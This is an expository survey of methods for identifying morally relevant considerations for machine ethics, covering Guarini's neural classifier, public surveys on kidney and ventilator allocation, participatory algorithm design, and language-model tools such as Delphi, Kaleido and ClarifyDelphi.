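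Guarini calls one of these networks the Moral Case Classifier. It reads a case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", "kills", "Jack", "in self-defence". The cases draw on two people, two actions, six motives and eight consequences, each represented by its own list of numbers. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units that build up a representation of the case, and 24 context units that store what it has read so far. Training pushes its single output unit towards 1 for permissible actions and −1 for impermissible ones. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267.

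The network learned much faster when Guarini gave it a target after each part of a case instead of only at the end, and some networks could not learn at all without the intermediate targets.

Several cases come from Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. She imagined that you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. She compared this to pregnancy after rape, since in both cases someone has forced you to keep another alive. Critics reply that disconnecting the violinist only allows him to die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini trained the network on four cases of allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden, labelled acceptable, and four of killing for the same purpose, labelled unacceptable. The network then classified all 33 test cases of each kind the same way.

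### What the network treated as relevant

Guarini tested the features separately to find out what produced the network's verdicts. Given only "Jack kills Jill", the network classified the action as impermissible. He then replaced the verb with a list of numbers that had not appeared in its training, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and was freed from an imposed burden. The network classified this action as permissible. Killing seemed to count against an action and escaping a burden in favour of it. Guarini notes that he had never directly trained the network on killing alone, although giving it targets for parts of cases may have come close.

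He also examined the hidden units, which produce 24 values for each case and so locate it as a point in a 24-dimensional space. Along the direction in which the points varied most, permissible cases lay at one end and impermissible ones at the other. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people moved a case towards the impermissible end. Self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end. The training data did not specify which cases were alike, so this arrangement was a by-product of learning the verdicts.

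To measure resemblance, Guarini used the Mahalanobis distance between a case $x$ and a group of cases with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $S$:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The distance measure gives less weight to a gap in directions where the group itself varies widely. By this measure, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network classified it as impermissible. According to Guarini, freedom from the burden outweighs killing in the hidden layer, but the connections to the output reverse the balance. Each feature keeps its direction throughout, but its strength changes. He accepts that another measure of distance might give a different result.

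Someone hoping to read a normative graph off the network would therefore find polarities more easily than weights.

### Whether learning without explicit principles is enough

Guarini concludes that the network does not support Dancy's view. If "killing to escape a burden" affected the verdict only as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why adding or removing one part shifted a case in a regular way. A network that learned nothing general about any feature would also have no basis for classifying a new case. He thinks contributory standards describe the network better. In the weak version he prefers, a standard fixes whether a feature counts for or against an action, but how much it counts may vary from case to case.

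Guarini's earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, presents such standards as attempts to state the respects in which cases resemble one another. Someone who argues that abortion is like disconnecting the violinist has to be able to name the shared features. On this account, the classifier can learn to sort cases without explicit principles, but it cannot argue about them because it cannot name such features. It also cannot reflect on its verdicts or revise them. Guarini suggests that another process could extract the standards implicit in the network and state them, though it might get them wrong.

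The evidence that morality itself has this form is weaker, because the person who chose the features and the training verdicts may well have had such standards in mind. A network that learned those verdicts would then tend to reproduce the pattern.

The choice of features also limits what the network can add to a graph. Apart from the names Jack and Jill, the phrases were included because they plausibly matter. The network could learn that one of them is irrelevant, but it could not discover a consideration that they leave out. For example, its input would be the same whether Jack had begged Jill to let him die or had wanted to live.

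Guarini's tests also did not establish each feature's type. He distinguishes contributors from enablers, disablers, amplifiers and attenuators, almost the same categories as in a normative graph, but he had not yet analysed whether any of the network's features also modified others. This could be hard to determine. In his own example, planning makes a bank robber's killings worse, but careful planning to kill only within the laws of war might make killing in a war of self-defence less bad. A graph would have to include planning twice, as an amplifier and as an attenuator, with undercutters to switch off whichever did not apply.

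Later researchers used neural networks to help people improve a list of moral principles, without inspecting the networks' hidden units. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) compares neural networks with simpler models built from moral principles, using decisions from the Moral Machine. The networks' accuracy estimates how well any model could predict these decisions, so if a simpler model is much less accurate, that suggests it lacks something. An expanded model adds two principles, one of which is that allowing harm is better than doing it, so it penalises any side that the car can save only by swerving. As with GenEth's contradictions, people still have to think of what might be missing.

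### Reducing the hand-coding

Language models can now do much of the transcription that SIROCCO required. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a system for professional ethics committees that builds on McLaren's work. A language model extracts nine kinds of item from a case: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. Formal definitions restrict what the model may enter under each heading, and a user reviews the results.

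The paper's example is a recent opinion of the engineers' board about the use of AI in engineering. ProEthica extracted more than 130 items, including the engineer's lack of competence in AI and an obligation to verify AI-generated designs. The user edited five definitions, approved three new classes and adjusted one causal chain. The system then identified conflicts, such as the one between timely delivery and validation, and found 23 similar precedents. It also listed five things the engineer could have done instead, including hiring a specialist and declining the project.

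This is far less work than transcribing the case by hand. But Rauch and Weber report no test of accuracy, so the small number of corrections might reflect good extraction or a lenient reviewer. Also, none of the nine headings corresponds to a modifier or an undercutter. For example, ProEthica records the engineer's inexperience as a state. In a normative graph, that inexperience could be a reason to decline the project or an amplifier of the reason to verify the designs, and the user would have to decide which.

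Other researchers leave the cases in ordinary language. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) presents a dataset of 51 dilemmas in scientific research, each with a description and a short expert opinion, along with 145 further cases from engineering and other fields. Plain text is easy to collect and can include facts that a fixed vocabulary might leave out. But an expert's paragraph can mix the reasons, the facts that weaken them and the recommended action, and a person or program has to separate these before adding them to a graph.

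## Asking the public and the people affected

Most of the structures described so far came from designers, ethicists and professional boards. Some researchers think that the people who live with a system should say what it takes into account. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) argue that people often know their own needs best, and that a policy is more legitimate if the people it governs helped to make it. They mention that Boston never adopted software designed to set its school start times. The software's designers had tried to reduce racial disparities but had not considered other things that mattered to the people affected.

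Asking people what should count is different from asking them how much it should count. *CALMA* (2025) describes group discussions about how language models should behave, in which participants drew this distinction themselves, separating which dimensions matter from where a model should stand on each.

The Moral Machine, the best-known survey in machine ethics, asked only about trade-offs. In this online experiment, whose results appeared in 2018, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The researchers chose nine attributes to vary: the potential victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status; whether they were passengers or pedestrians; whether the pedestrians were crossing legally; and whether the car had to swerve. Researchers can use the answers to estimate precisely how much people care about a pedestrian's age, but not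 to discover that people care about something that never varied, such as whether a passenger had told the car to speed.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviews 80 papers on participatory AI and finds that most researchers consult people about particular settings and keep the main design decisions for themselves.

### The kidney-exchange study

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked the public both questions. Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. A kidney exchange finds other pairs in the same position and arranges swaps between them. Several countries use an algorithm to choose the swaps, and committees set the weights that give some patients priority, often in an ad hoc way. Freedman and colleagues wanted to base these weights on ordinary people's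 moral judgements.

In the first survey, 100 people recruited online each named four attributes of patients that a policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and discarded those that the US exchange already used, such as medical compatibility. They considered only categories with more supporters than opponents.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
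|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health the patient can control, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems unrelated to the kidneys | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future after surgery | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Support dropped sharply after the third category, so they kept only the first three. For the second survey, they gave each category two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people chose who should get the kidney in every pair, which produced 8,092 choices.

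Freedman and colleagues turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest. If profiles $i$ and $j$ have scores $p_i$ and $p_j$, the probability that a respondent prefers $i$ is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The young, healthy patient who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons and received a score of 1. The old patient with cancer who drank heavily won 6% and scored 0.003.

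They also fitted a simpler model in which each attribute has the same effect whatever the other two are. In this model, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and cancer by 0.29. (The printed scores do not multiply correctly, apparently because some are listed beside the wrong profiles. These factors come from the arrangement that multiplies correctly and is closest to the directly estimated scores.) The model therefore gives a 70-year-old heavy drinker without cancer a score of about 0.012, close to the 0.011 estimated directly from people's choices. The other profiles match almost as well. Multiplying scores is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so average opinion behaves much like a normative graph with three reasons and no modifiers.

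### Using the scores to break ties

The adapted algorithm works in two steps. It first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, $Q$, without considering who they are. It then looks among the solutions of that size for the one with the highest total score:

$$\max \sum_c \Big(\sum_{v \in c} w_v\Big)\, x_c \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{c \ni v} x_c \leq 1 \ \text{ for every } v, \qquad \sum_c |c|\, x_c \geq Q$$

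Here $c$ is a possible cycle of swaps, $x_c$ is 1 if the cycle goes ahead and 0 otherwise, $|c|$ is the number of patients in it, and $w_v$ is the score of the patient in pair $v$. The first constraint stops a pair from joining two cycles. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties because they had never asked whether two patients of one kind matter more than three of another.

They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The original algorithm matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile. The new one matched about the same number overall, but it matched patients with the best profile nearly twice as often as those with the worst. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

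Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order hardly changed the results. So for breaking ties, the exact weights matter much less than the order of the profiles, which depends on which attributes were on the list. The list left out dependents, although 18 of the 100 people in the first survey had mentioned them, so a mother of three gets the same score as a childless patient of the same age, health and drinking habits.

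### What people mean by an attribute

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. The participants first said which attributes should count, then compared three pairs of patients and explained their choices. Their explanations included much that a list of attributes would miss.

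Many participants thought dependents mattered but disagreed about how. Some cared only whether a patient had any, not how many, because losing a parent is terrible even for one child. Others counted dependents only if they were young. Several participants ignored time on the waiting list until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some were reluctant to hold obesity against a patient if its cause was genetic or social. In a normative graph, the children's age and the cause of the obesity would be modifiers or undercutters, and a survey that covers only the number of dependents and the degree of obesity leaves them out.

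A single attribute can also matter for two different reasons. Some participants counted smoking or drinking against patients because it suggested that they would not look after the new kidney. Others held patients responsible for having damaged their health. Successful treatment for addiction would weaken the first reason but not necessarily the second, so a graph with one entry for "smoked" could not represent both views.

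Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. Every attribute in the kidney-exchange study had only two values, so a threshold could not show up there, and the study's tidy averages are not evidence against this finding.

Four participants changed their minds as they talked. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, but then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. People can also answer the same dilemma differently at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave people the same kidney dilemmas in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 30 participants in one study and 82 in another. People departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time on controversial dilemmas, and less than 1% of the time on the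 easy ones in the second study. Someone whose answer changes might be answering carelessly or might have thought of a different consideration that day, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

### What people forget to mention

Answers to open questions depend on what comes to mind. Freedman and colleagues suspected that more people would have accepted criminal record as relevant if asked about it directly. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) asked 525 people in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic to name features that doctors should consider when there are too few ventilators. Only 3% mentioned pregnancy. But when they showed 505 other people a list of 30 features, 86% said that pregnancy should count in a patient's favour, making it one of the two most widely supported features. They would have dropped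 pregnancy if they had kept only the most popular answers from the first survey, as Freedman and colleagues did.

The second survey also measured polarity, which the first could not. Respondents rated each feature from −3 (strongly against the patient) to +3 (strongly in favour), with 0 for features that should not count. The results show that a majority can agree that a feature is relevant but disagree about whether it counts for or against a patient. A low chance of survival counted against the patient for 51% of respondents and in the patient's favour for 28%, perhaps because some wanted to help whoever was worst off. Obesity counted against the patient for 25% and in the patient's favour for 25%, while half were neutral.

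Sorting free-text answers into categories loses information. In the first ventilator survey, some people answered that age should matter and others that younger people should get priority, and a coder filed both answers under age. Criminal history was another broad category. When Chan and colleagues divided it for the second survey, people thought a patient's violent crimes should lower their priority but were neutral on average about non-violent ones.

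A closed question can build in the assumption that something is relevant. In a survey of 1,184 people, *Exploring Public Perspectives on Organ Donation in Makkah, Saudi Arabia* reports that 49% thought a recipient's smoking status was not important, while 45% preferred non-smokers. For age, the reported answers are under 18, under 40 and under 60, and their shares add up to 100%. No one is recorded as saying that age should not matter, apparently because that was not an option.

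### Letting stakeholders build their own models

Lee and colleagues involved people for much longer, working for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from donors such as grocery shops to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Twenty-three people, including staff, donors, volunteers and workers at recipient organisations, helped design an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go.

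The factors came from earlier research with the charity's stakeholders, reported by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. The WeBuildAI team kept those that people had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. This left eight: travel time, the size of the organisation, its clients' access to food, local income, local poverty, the time since its last donation, the number of recent donations and the type of food. The data requirement is practical rather than ethical, since a factor can matter a great deal even if nobody records it.

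Each participant could then decide which of the eight counted in their own model. They made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of imaginary recipients, and a program fitted a weighted sum to their answers. Fifteen of them then also wrote a scoring rule directly. When these 15 compared their two models, ten preferred the one learned from their choices and five preferred the rule they had written.

The two methods sometimes gave different structures for the same person. One volunteer favoured large organisations in some comparisons and small ones in others, but when writing her rule she decided that size should not matter. The comparisons reminded one member of staff of daily operations, and she emphasised travel time in them, but she emphasised poverty and income in her rule. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons. People who do both tasks can notice such conflicts, which neither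 a list of attributes nor a set of choices would reveal by itself.

For every donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With $m$ recipients, the one in position $k$ gets $m - k$ points, and the highest total wins. Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than the staff had, with no loss of efficiency. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, fell from 68 to 42.

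The people who eat the food took no part, so workers at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity didn't have their contact details for privacy reasons. Participants wanted a human dispatcher to make the final decision, partly because a dispatcher knows things that the eight factors leave out. One staff member gave the example of a place where people love peaches and bake pies with them.

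### Finding values in what people have written

*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) starts from opinions people have already expressed. Guided by language-processing software, annotators read a collection of texts about a policy and name the values behind them. They work together to produce a list of values for that context. This could reduce the problem of forgotten features, because nobody has to think of every feature unprompted.

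In a study by Liscio and colleagues, six annotators made lists of values for COVID-19 measures and for sustainable energy. Two policy experts and 52 crowd workers then judged the lists. The researchers found that the values were specific to their context, easy to understand and consistent between annotators.

That consistency is partly a matter of interpretation. One group's list for COVID-19 had twelve values and another's had eight, and only autonomy appeared on both under the same name. Other values clearly overlap, such as "economic prosperity" and "economic security". If values within a single list overlapped, a normative graph would count the same consideration twice. Participants in the *CALMA* discussions faced this problem when they wondered whether factual accuracy and citing sources were one dimension or two.

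A value is also more abstract than a reason. If fairness is on the list, somebody still has to work out which facts about a lockdown make it unfair, just as designers who start from Ross's duties have to work out what falls under justice.

### Who should decide what is relevant

Experts and the public disagree about which considerations are relevant. The British Medical Association's 2020 guideline on ventilators excluded age as a criterion, but 81% of people in the surveys by Chan and colleagues named age as relevant. The guideline gave priority to essential workers, including all hospital staff, but fewer than half of the people surveyed wanted to favour hospital staff who did not treat COVID-19 patients. The guideline did not mention dependents, whereas 57% of people wanted them to count in a patient's favour.

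The Andersons would follow the ethicists wherever ethicists agree. *Should Adherence to Medical Recommendations Be a Requirement for Kidney Transplant Candidacy?* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that when ethical principles conflict, the people whom the system affects are best placed to judge which goals should come first, although clinicians now largely control patient selection. Freedman and colleagues would want doctors to explain the prognosis for skin cancer in remission, but they doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much it matters that a patient has small children. This distinction seems right and suggests that no single group should write the whole graph.

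It is harder to tell whether a survey of what people believe is relevant gives evidence of what is relevant. Freedman and colleagues point out that voting can be used to estimate an underlying truth. The classic argument for this assumes that people judge independently and are right more often than not. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, so adding up the votes makes a wrong answer more likely.

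People's answers are not fully independent either. Age came first in both the kidney survey (80%) and the ventilator survey (81%), but the instructions for both had given age as an example.

The explanations people give are often better evidence than the totals. When Chan and colleagues asked why age mattered, 64% of the explanations were medical, such as life expectancy or the chance of recovery. In the second survey, which listed those features separately, only 21% said that being older should count against a patient. So life expectancy and the chance of recovery probably belong in the graph, and age itself may not. The case for counting dependents can also be judged by the reasons given for it. Chan and colleagues suggest that if essential workers deserve priority because society relies on them, people who care for children or elderly relatives may deserve it too. The strength of that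 argument doesn't depend on how many people accept it.

Chan and colleagues draw no direct moral conclusions from their surveys, but they think policymakers may still want to respond to the community's values. A health service could reasonably leave a consideration out of the graph because most patients reject it, even though their rejection doesn't show that it is irrelevant.

### When people name discriminatory features

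Some people name features that others consider discriminatory. In the first ventilator survey, 56% said that race must not count, but 4% said that it should. Freedman and colleagues therefore require a feature to have more supporters than opponents. They also left race out of the patients' descriptions, because the algorithm might otherwise have learned a bias that the respondents would reject. Lee and colleagues used their own judgement and withheld the addresses and types of the recipient organisations, because these might have indicated the race, sex or age of the organisations' clients.

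Requiring a majority protects a minority only if most people object to the discrimination. The majority view can also depend on who answers and how researchers ask the question. Criminal record passed the test in the kidney survey by nine votes to four, and people in the second ventilator survey held violent crimes against the patients who had committed them. But *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that most people in a survey about livers, which had 172 usable responses, considered past crime irrelevant. Leaving out a feature may not remove its influence, because other features may be correlated with it, as obesity is with poverty.

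Whether people want a sensitive feature to count for or against someone also matters. More than three quarters of respondents in the second ventilator survey said that belonging to a racial minority should make no difference. Those who did count it leaned towards giving minority patients priority, so a designer who removes race as discriminatory would mostly be rejecting proposals to favour minorities.

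A normative graph cannot record a decision to exclude a fact. If people agree that race must not count, the graph contains no reason about race, just as it would if nobody had thought of it. Unless the designers keep a separate list of excluded facts, someone who later extends the graph could add one without knowing that people had ruled it out.

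## Drawing considerations from language models

Expert lists, rulings and surveys include a consideration only if somebody thinks of it, and people often overlook some, as happened with pregnancy in the first ventilator survey. A language model can list considerations for any case in seconds. It has learned from a vast amount of writing in which people have argued about almost everything they care about, so it might suggest what matters even in a case that no designer anticipated.

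For example, somebody once asked an AI system about giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf. Researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 list the considerations relevant to this gift, and it listed generosity in favour and the duty to consider other people's needs against. An expert's list might cover both under beneficence, but someone would still have to notice that deaf pupils may get little from a speaker.

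### Delphi's verdicts

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, the system that received the question. A user describes an action in a few words, and Delphi returns a verdict such as bad, OK or good. It learned from 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes these judgements as a record of what people generally find acceptable.

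Delphi gives no reasons for its verdicts, so it contributes little to a normative graph. A designer could change the description one detail at a time and see whether the verdict changes, much as Guarini did with his classifier, but would have to think of the details first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that critics objected to the narrow demographics behind Delphi's data and to its makers presenting it as a future source of moral judgements, when it only reproduced the judgements in its data. The second objection applies to any method that draws on what people have written, because a consideration that people often cite may still be irrelevant.

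### Value Kaleidoscope

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, used GPT-4 to list considerations rather than give verdicts. They took 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi's public demonstration and prompted the model to list the values, rights and duties that bear on each. GPT-4 also explained every item and labelled it as supporting the act, opposing it, or possibly doing either. The dataset, ValuePrism, contains 218,000 items, about seven for each situation, and cost little more than $1,000 to generate.

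One situation, driving 50 mph over the limit to get your wife to hospital, is close to a case from GenEth. The first three columns of the table come from the dataset, and the last column gives the fact each item seems to depend on.

| Item | Kind | Label | Underlying fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | value | supports | she may need urgent treatment |
| Access to healthcare | right | supports | she may need urgent treatment |
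| Protecting one's family | duty | supports | she may need urgent treatment |
| Safety | value | opposes | speeding endangers people |
| Safety of other road users | right | opposes | speeding endangers people |
| Driving responsibly | duty | opposes | speeding endangers people |
| Respect for the law | value | opposes | speeding is illegal |
| Obeying the law | duty | opposes | speeding is illegal |

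Each item resembles a reason in a normative graph, and its label supplies the polarity. But the eight items rest on only three facts, so a graph that included all eight would count each fact two or three times, which can change the verdict. Suppose her need weighs 5, the danger 2 and the illegality 4. If each fact counts once, the reasons against speeding outweigh the reasons for it by 6 to 5. If every item gets the weight of its fact, the reasons for speeding outweigh those against it by 15 to 14.

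The label "either" has no counterpart in a graph, but it can point to a missing fact. When GPT-4 considered using a friend's coupon, it labelled honesty "either" and explained that using the coupon is honest if the friend allowed it and may be dishonest otherwise. The polarity therefore depends on whether the friend gave permission, a fact that a designer could then look for and add.

### How Kaleido scores relevance

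Sorensen and colleagues used the dataset to train a smaller model, Kaleido, which they released publicly. Given a situation, it can generate values, rights and duties, explain them, and score each one for relevance and valence (whether it supports or opposes the act). To produce a list, the full system works in three steps:

1. It generates 100 candidate items.
2. It discards those with low relevance scores.
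3. It removes items that are too similar to a higher-scoring item of the same kind.

The last step compares values only with values, rights with rights and duties with duties, so it would not remove the repetition in the speeding example.

Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido to judge relevance by using the items GPT-4 listed for a situation as relevant examples and items from other situations as irrelevant ones. For instance, honesty is relevant to lying to protect a friend's feelings, and economic well-being is not. As they acknowledge, this trains the model to predict what GPT-4 would have listed, which may differ from what people find relevant. Most of the irrelevant examples are probably easy to recognise, so the training includes few items that sound plausible but don't matter.

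The correlation between Kaleido's relevance scores and the share of people who found each item relevant was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the size of the model. This may understate Kaleido's ability, because the items apparently all came from GPT-4's lists and people agreed that most of them were relevant, which left little variation to predict.

Sorensen and colleagues also combine the two scores into a verdict on an act $a$:

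$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a)\, V(v \mid a)$$

Here $R(v \mid a)$ is the relevance of item $v$ and $V(v \mid a)$ is its valence. The sum resembles the balance of an option in a normative graph, with relevance in place of weight. Relevance is the probability that an item bears on the act at all, not how much the item matters. Breaking the speed limit is almost certainly relevant to the hospital trip, yet it may matter far less than a small chance that the patient will die. A designer could therefore take the items and their polarities from Kaleido but would need another source for the weights.

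Kaleido's scores respond to context. Consent may count for or against "Leticia kisses Marco", but it counts against the kiss if the description adds that Marco doesn't agree. If the description adds that Marco is sick, health becomes relevant and also counts against the kiss. The model scores each new description afresh and doesn't record which added fact affected which consideration. A designer could try to infer this by comparing the lists of considerations with and without the added fact. If the duty to keep a promise disappeared from the cake example once the description said that your mother had released you from it, the release would probably be an undercutter. A lower relevance score would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the promise matters less or only that the model has lower confidence that it matters.

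### What people thought of the lists

Sorensen and colleagues had three people check each item in a tenth of the dataset. All three approved of 91% of the items and 87% of the labels. The checkers could also add anything missing, and did so only 0.35% of the time.

That last figure is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because the ventilator surveys found that people often fail to think of a feature they would accept if they saw it. In a second study, 613 people from varied backgrounds judged items for 100 situations. They agreed with the items 81% of the time and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. Many wrote only "yes" or something that did not fit the format, so the true rate of omissions is unclear. Everyone in the second study lived in the United States, so they might not think of a consideration that the model's list omits because it is rare in American writing.

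Some of the items that people rejected were fluent but far-fetched. Only 24% agreed that killing a potato to save a frog might show a lack of respect for nature, and only 8% that tenants might owe their landlord a tip out of gratitude. Kaleido's list for showing a picture to a blind child includes creativity, because the picture would let the child "view the world through new eyes". Kaleido was also tested on ten terrible acts, including genocide, out of concern that a system built to find both sides would invent a defence of anything. It produced no supporting items. That result is reassuring about extreme cases, but far-fetched items are more likely to slip through in ordinary ones, where a designer has less reason to be suspicious.

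Polarities can also be wrong. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido lists the duty to follow traffic laws as opposing the act. This is a mistake if the phrase means driving at the speed limit, because the driver is then obeying the law.

### Asking for the missing fact

All these lists depend on what the description mentions. If it leaves out your mother's release, GPT-4 can't take that into account. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built ClarifyDelphi, which asks the user a question before giving a verdict. It is designed to choose the question whose possible answers would change the verdict most. If someone offers a cup of coffee, for example, whether they offer it to a colleague or a toddler matters much more than the time of day.

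They first collected questions from people who imagined a colleague asking for advice, and trained a model to write similar ones. They then improved it by reinforcement learning. For each question, a second model invents one answer that would strengthen the original verdict and one that would weaken it. The system adds each answer to the description, and Delphi assigns probabilities to the verdicts bad, OK and good. Let $P_s$ and $P_w$ be the two sets of probabilities and $M$ their average. The reward for the question is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

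$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_s(j)\log\frac{P_s(j)}{M(j)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_w(j)\log\frac{P_w(j)}{M(j)}$$

where $j$ ranges over the three verdicts. The reward is zero if both answers lead to the same probabilities and highest if no verdict is possible under both.

In a test of the questions, people judged a situation, then tried to think of one answer that would support their judgement and one that would reverse it. They could think of both for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 37% for a system that always asked "why". Another system wrote several questions and picked the one whose invented answers changed Delphi's judgement most. Its answers reversed Delphi's verdict more often than ClarifyDelphi's did (33% against 25%). But people could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions, so a fact that changes Delphi's verdict evidently does not always change a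 person's.

ClarifyDelphi is well suited to finding the considerations that the other methods tend to miss. Asked about eating the cake, it might produce a question such as "Does your mother still want you to eat it?" But it doesn't identify what type of consideration it has found. A fact that weakens a verdict could be an attenuator, an undercutter or a new reason on the other side. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, it is bad to be a snitch, but less bad if doing so would save someone's life. Saving a life is a strong reason to speak up, but it need not make the betrayal itself any less serious.

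### Whether models notice what matters

Most tests of moral reasoning use short dilemmas already stripped of irrelevant detail. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) suspected that this makes the task too easy. In *Discerning What Matters*, they compared six language models with lay people, first on twelve published dilemmas and then on twelve new stories that avoided morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones. Each answer listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified what else the writer would want to know. Almost 600 people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers.

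The table shows how often a rater would prefer a language model's choice of features to a lay person's, as estimated with the Bradley–Terry model that Freedman and colleagues also used for kidney exchange. A dash means no significant difference.

| Model | Published dilemmas | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
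| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

No model beat the lay people on the new stories, and three did worse. However, the comparison favoured the humans, because Kilov and colleagues used the best human answer to each case but each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people, either because expertise doesn't help with this task or because lay raters don't recognise it.

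*MoReBench* (2025) instead uses experts' criteria to evaluate models' reasoning. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each set. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying considerations. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, checked the reasoning of 14 models, including its own. On average, the models met 53% of the identification criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the fewest, at 32%, and the larger of two Qwen3 models met the most, at 69%, while GPT-5 met 56%. The models did slightly worse at explaining how considerations interact, which is the closest the benchmark comes to testing modifiers.

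These scores don't mean that models overlook half of what matters. Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, and the researchers could see only a summary of some models' reasoning. Even high-quality answers of about 500 words by other experts averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 on an overall score where 1 is perfect. A model also gets no credit for a relevant consideration that both experts missed, though a designer would value that contribution most.

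The models in both studies are now old. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight that were current in mid-2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 1,000 cases and added noise, such as irrelevant details, emotional stories or an unrelated conversation. Each model listed the relevant features of the cases with and without the noise. A separate program converted the features into lists of numbers to measure how similar their meanings were. Features from the clean and noisy versions of a case had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently had little effect on their content.

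This is good evidence that current models are hard to distract, but weaker evidence that their lists are complete. A model that overlooked the same feature in both versions would not score any lower. The average can also hide a new omission, and in the cake example a single omission reversed the verdict. Suppose a model lists ten features in the clean version and drops one in the noisy version. If nine match perfectly and the missing one scores 0.61, which is typical of unrelated cases, the average is still 0.96.

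The cases were also easier in one respect than the new stories of 2025, which avoided moral vocabulary. The researchers kept only cases with enough of it and favoured the clearest examples. Models may rely on these cues. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined internal features that seem to detect moral content and found that many respond to the word "morally". They were active for a sentence about a harvest when it ended in that word, but not for moral content without it. A designer who wants a model to draw considerations from plain reports, such as a nurse's notes, should therefore test it on such reports.

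### Building graphs from text

A list of considerations still lacks the links between them. Researchers in argument mining, who extract the structure of arguments from text, have begun to use language models to find such links. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) presents a system that turns prose into a graph of claims and the reasons for and against them. The system enforces a consistent output format and comes with a small set of annotated examples from a textbook on argumentation.

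*GroundWork* (2026) specifies more fully what a graph may contain. It gives every node a type and fixes which types each kind of link may connect. It also records where each node came from and keeps the graph extracted from documents separate from the one people edit during an inquiry. Similar rules could stop a language model from attaching an attenuator directly to an option, and a record of sources would let an ethicist check whether a consideration came from a case file or from the model.

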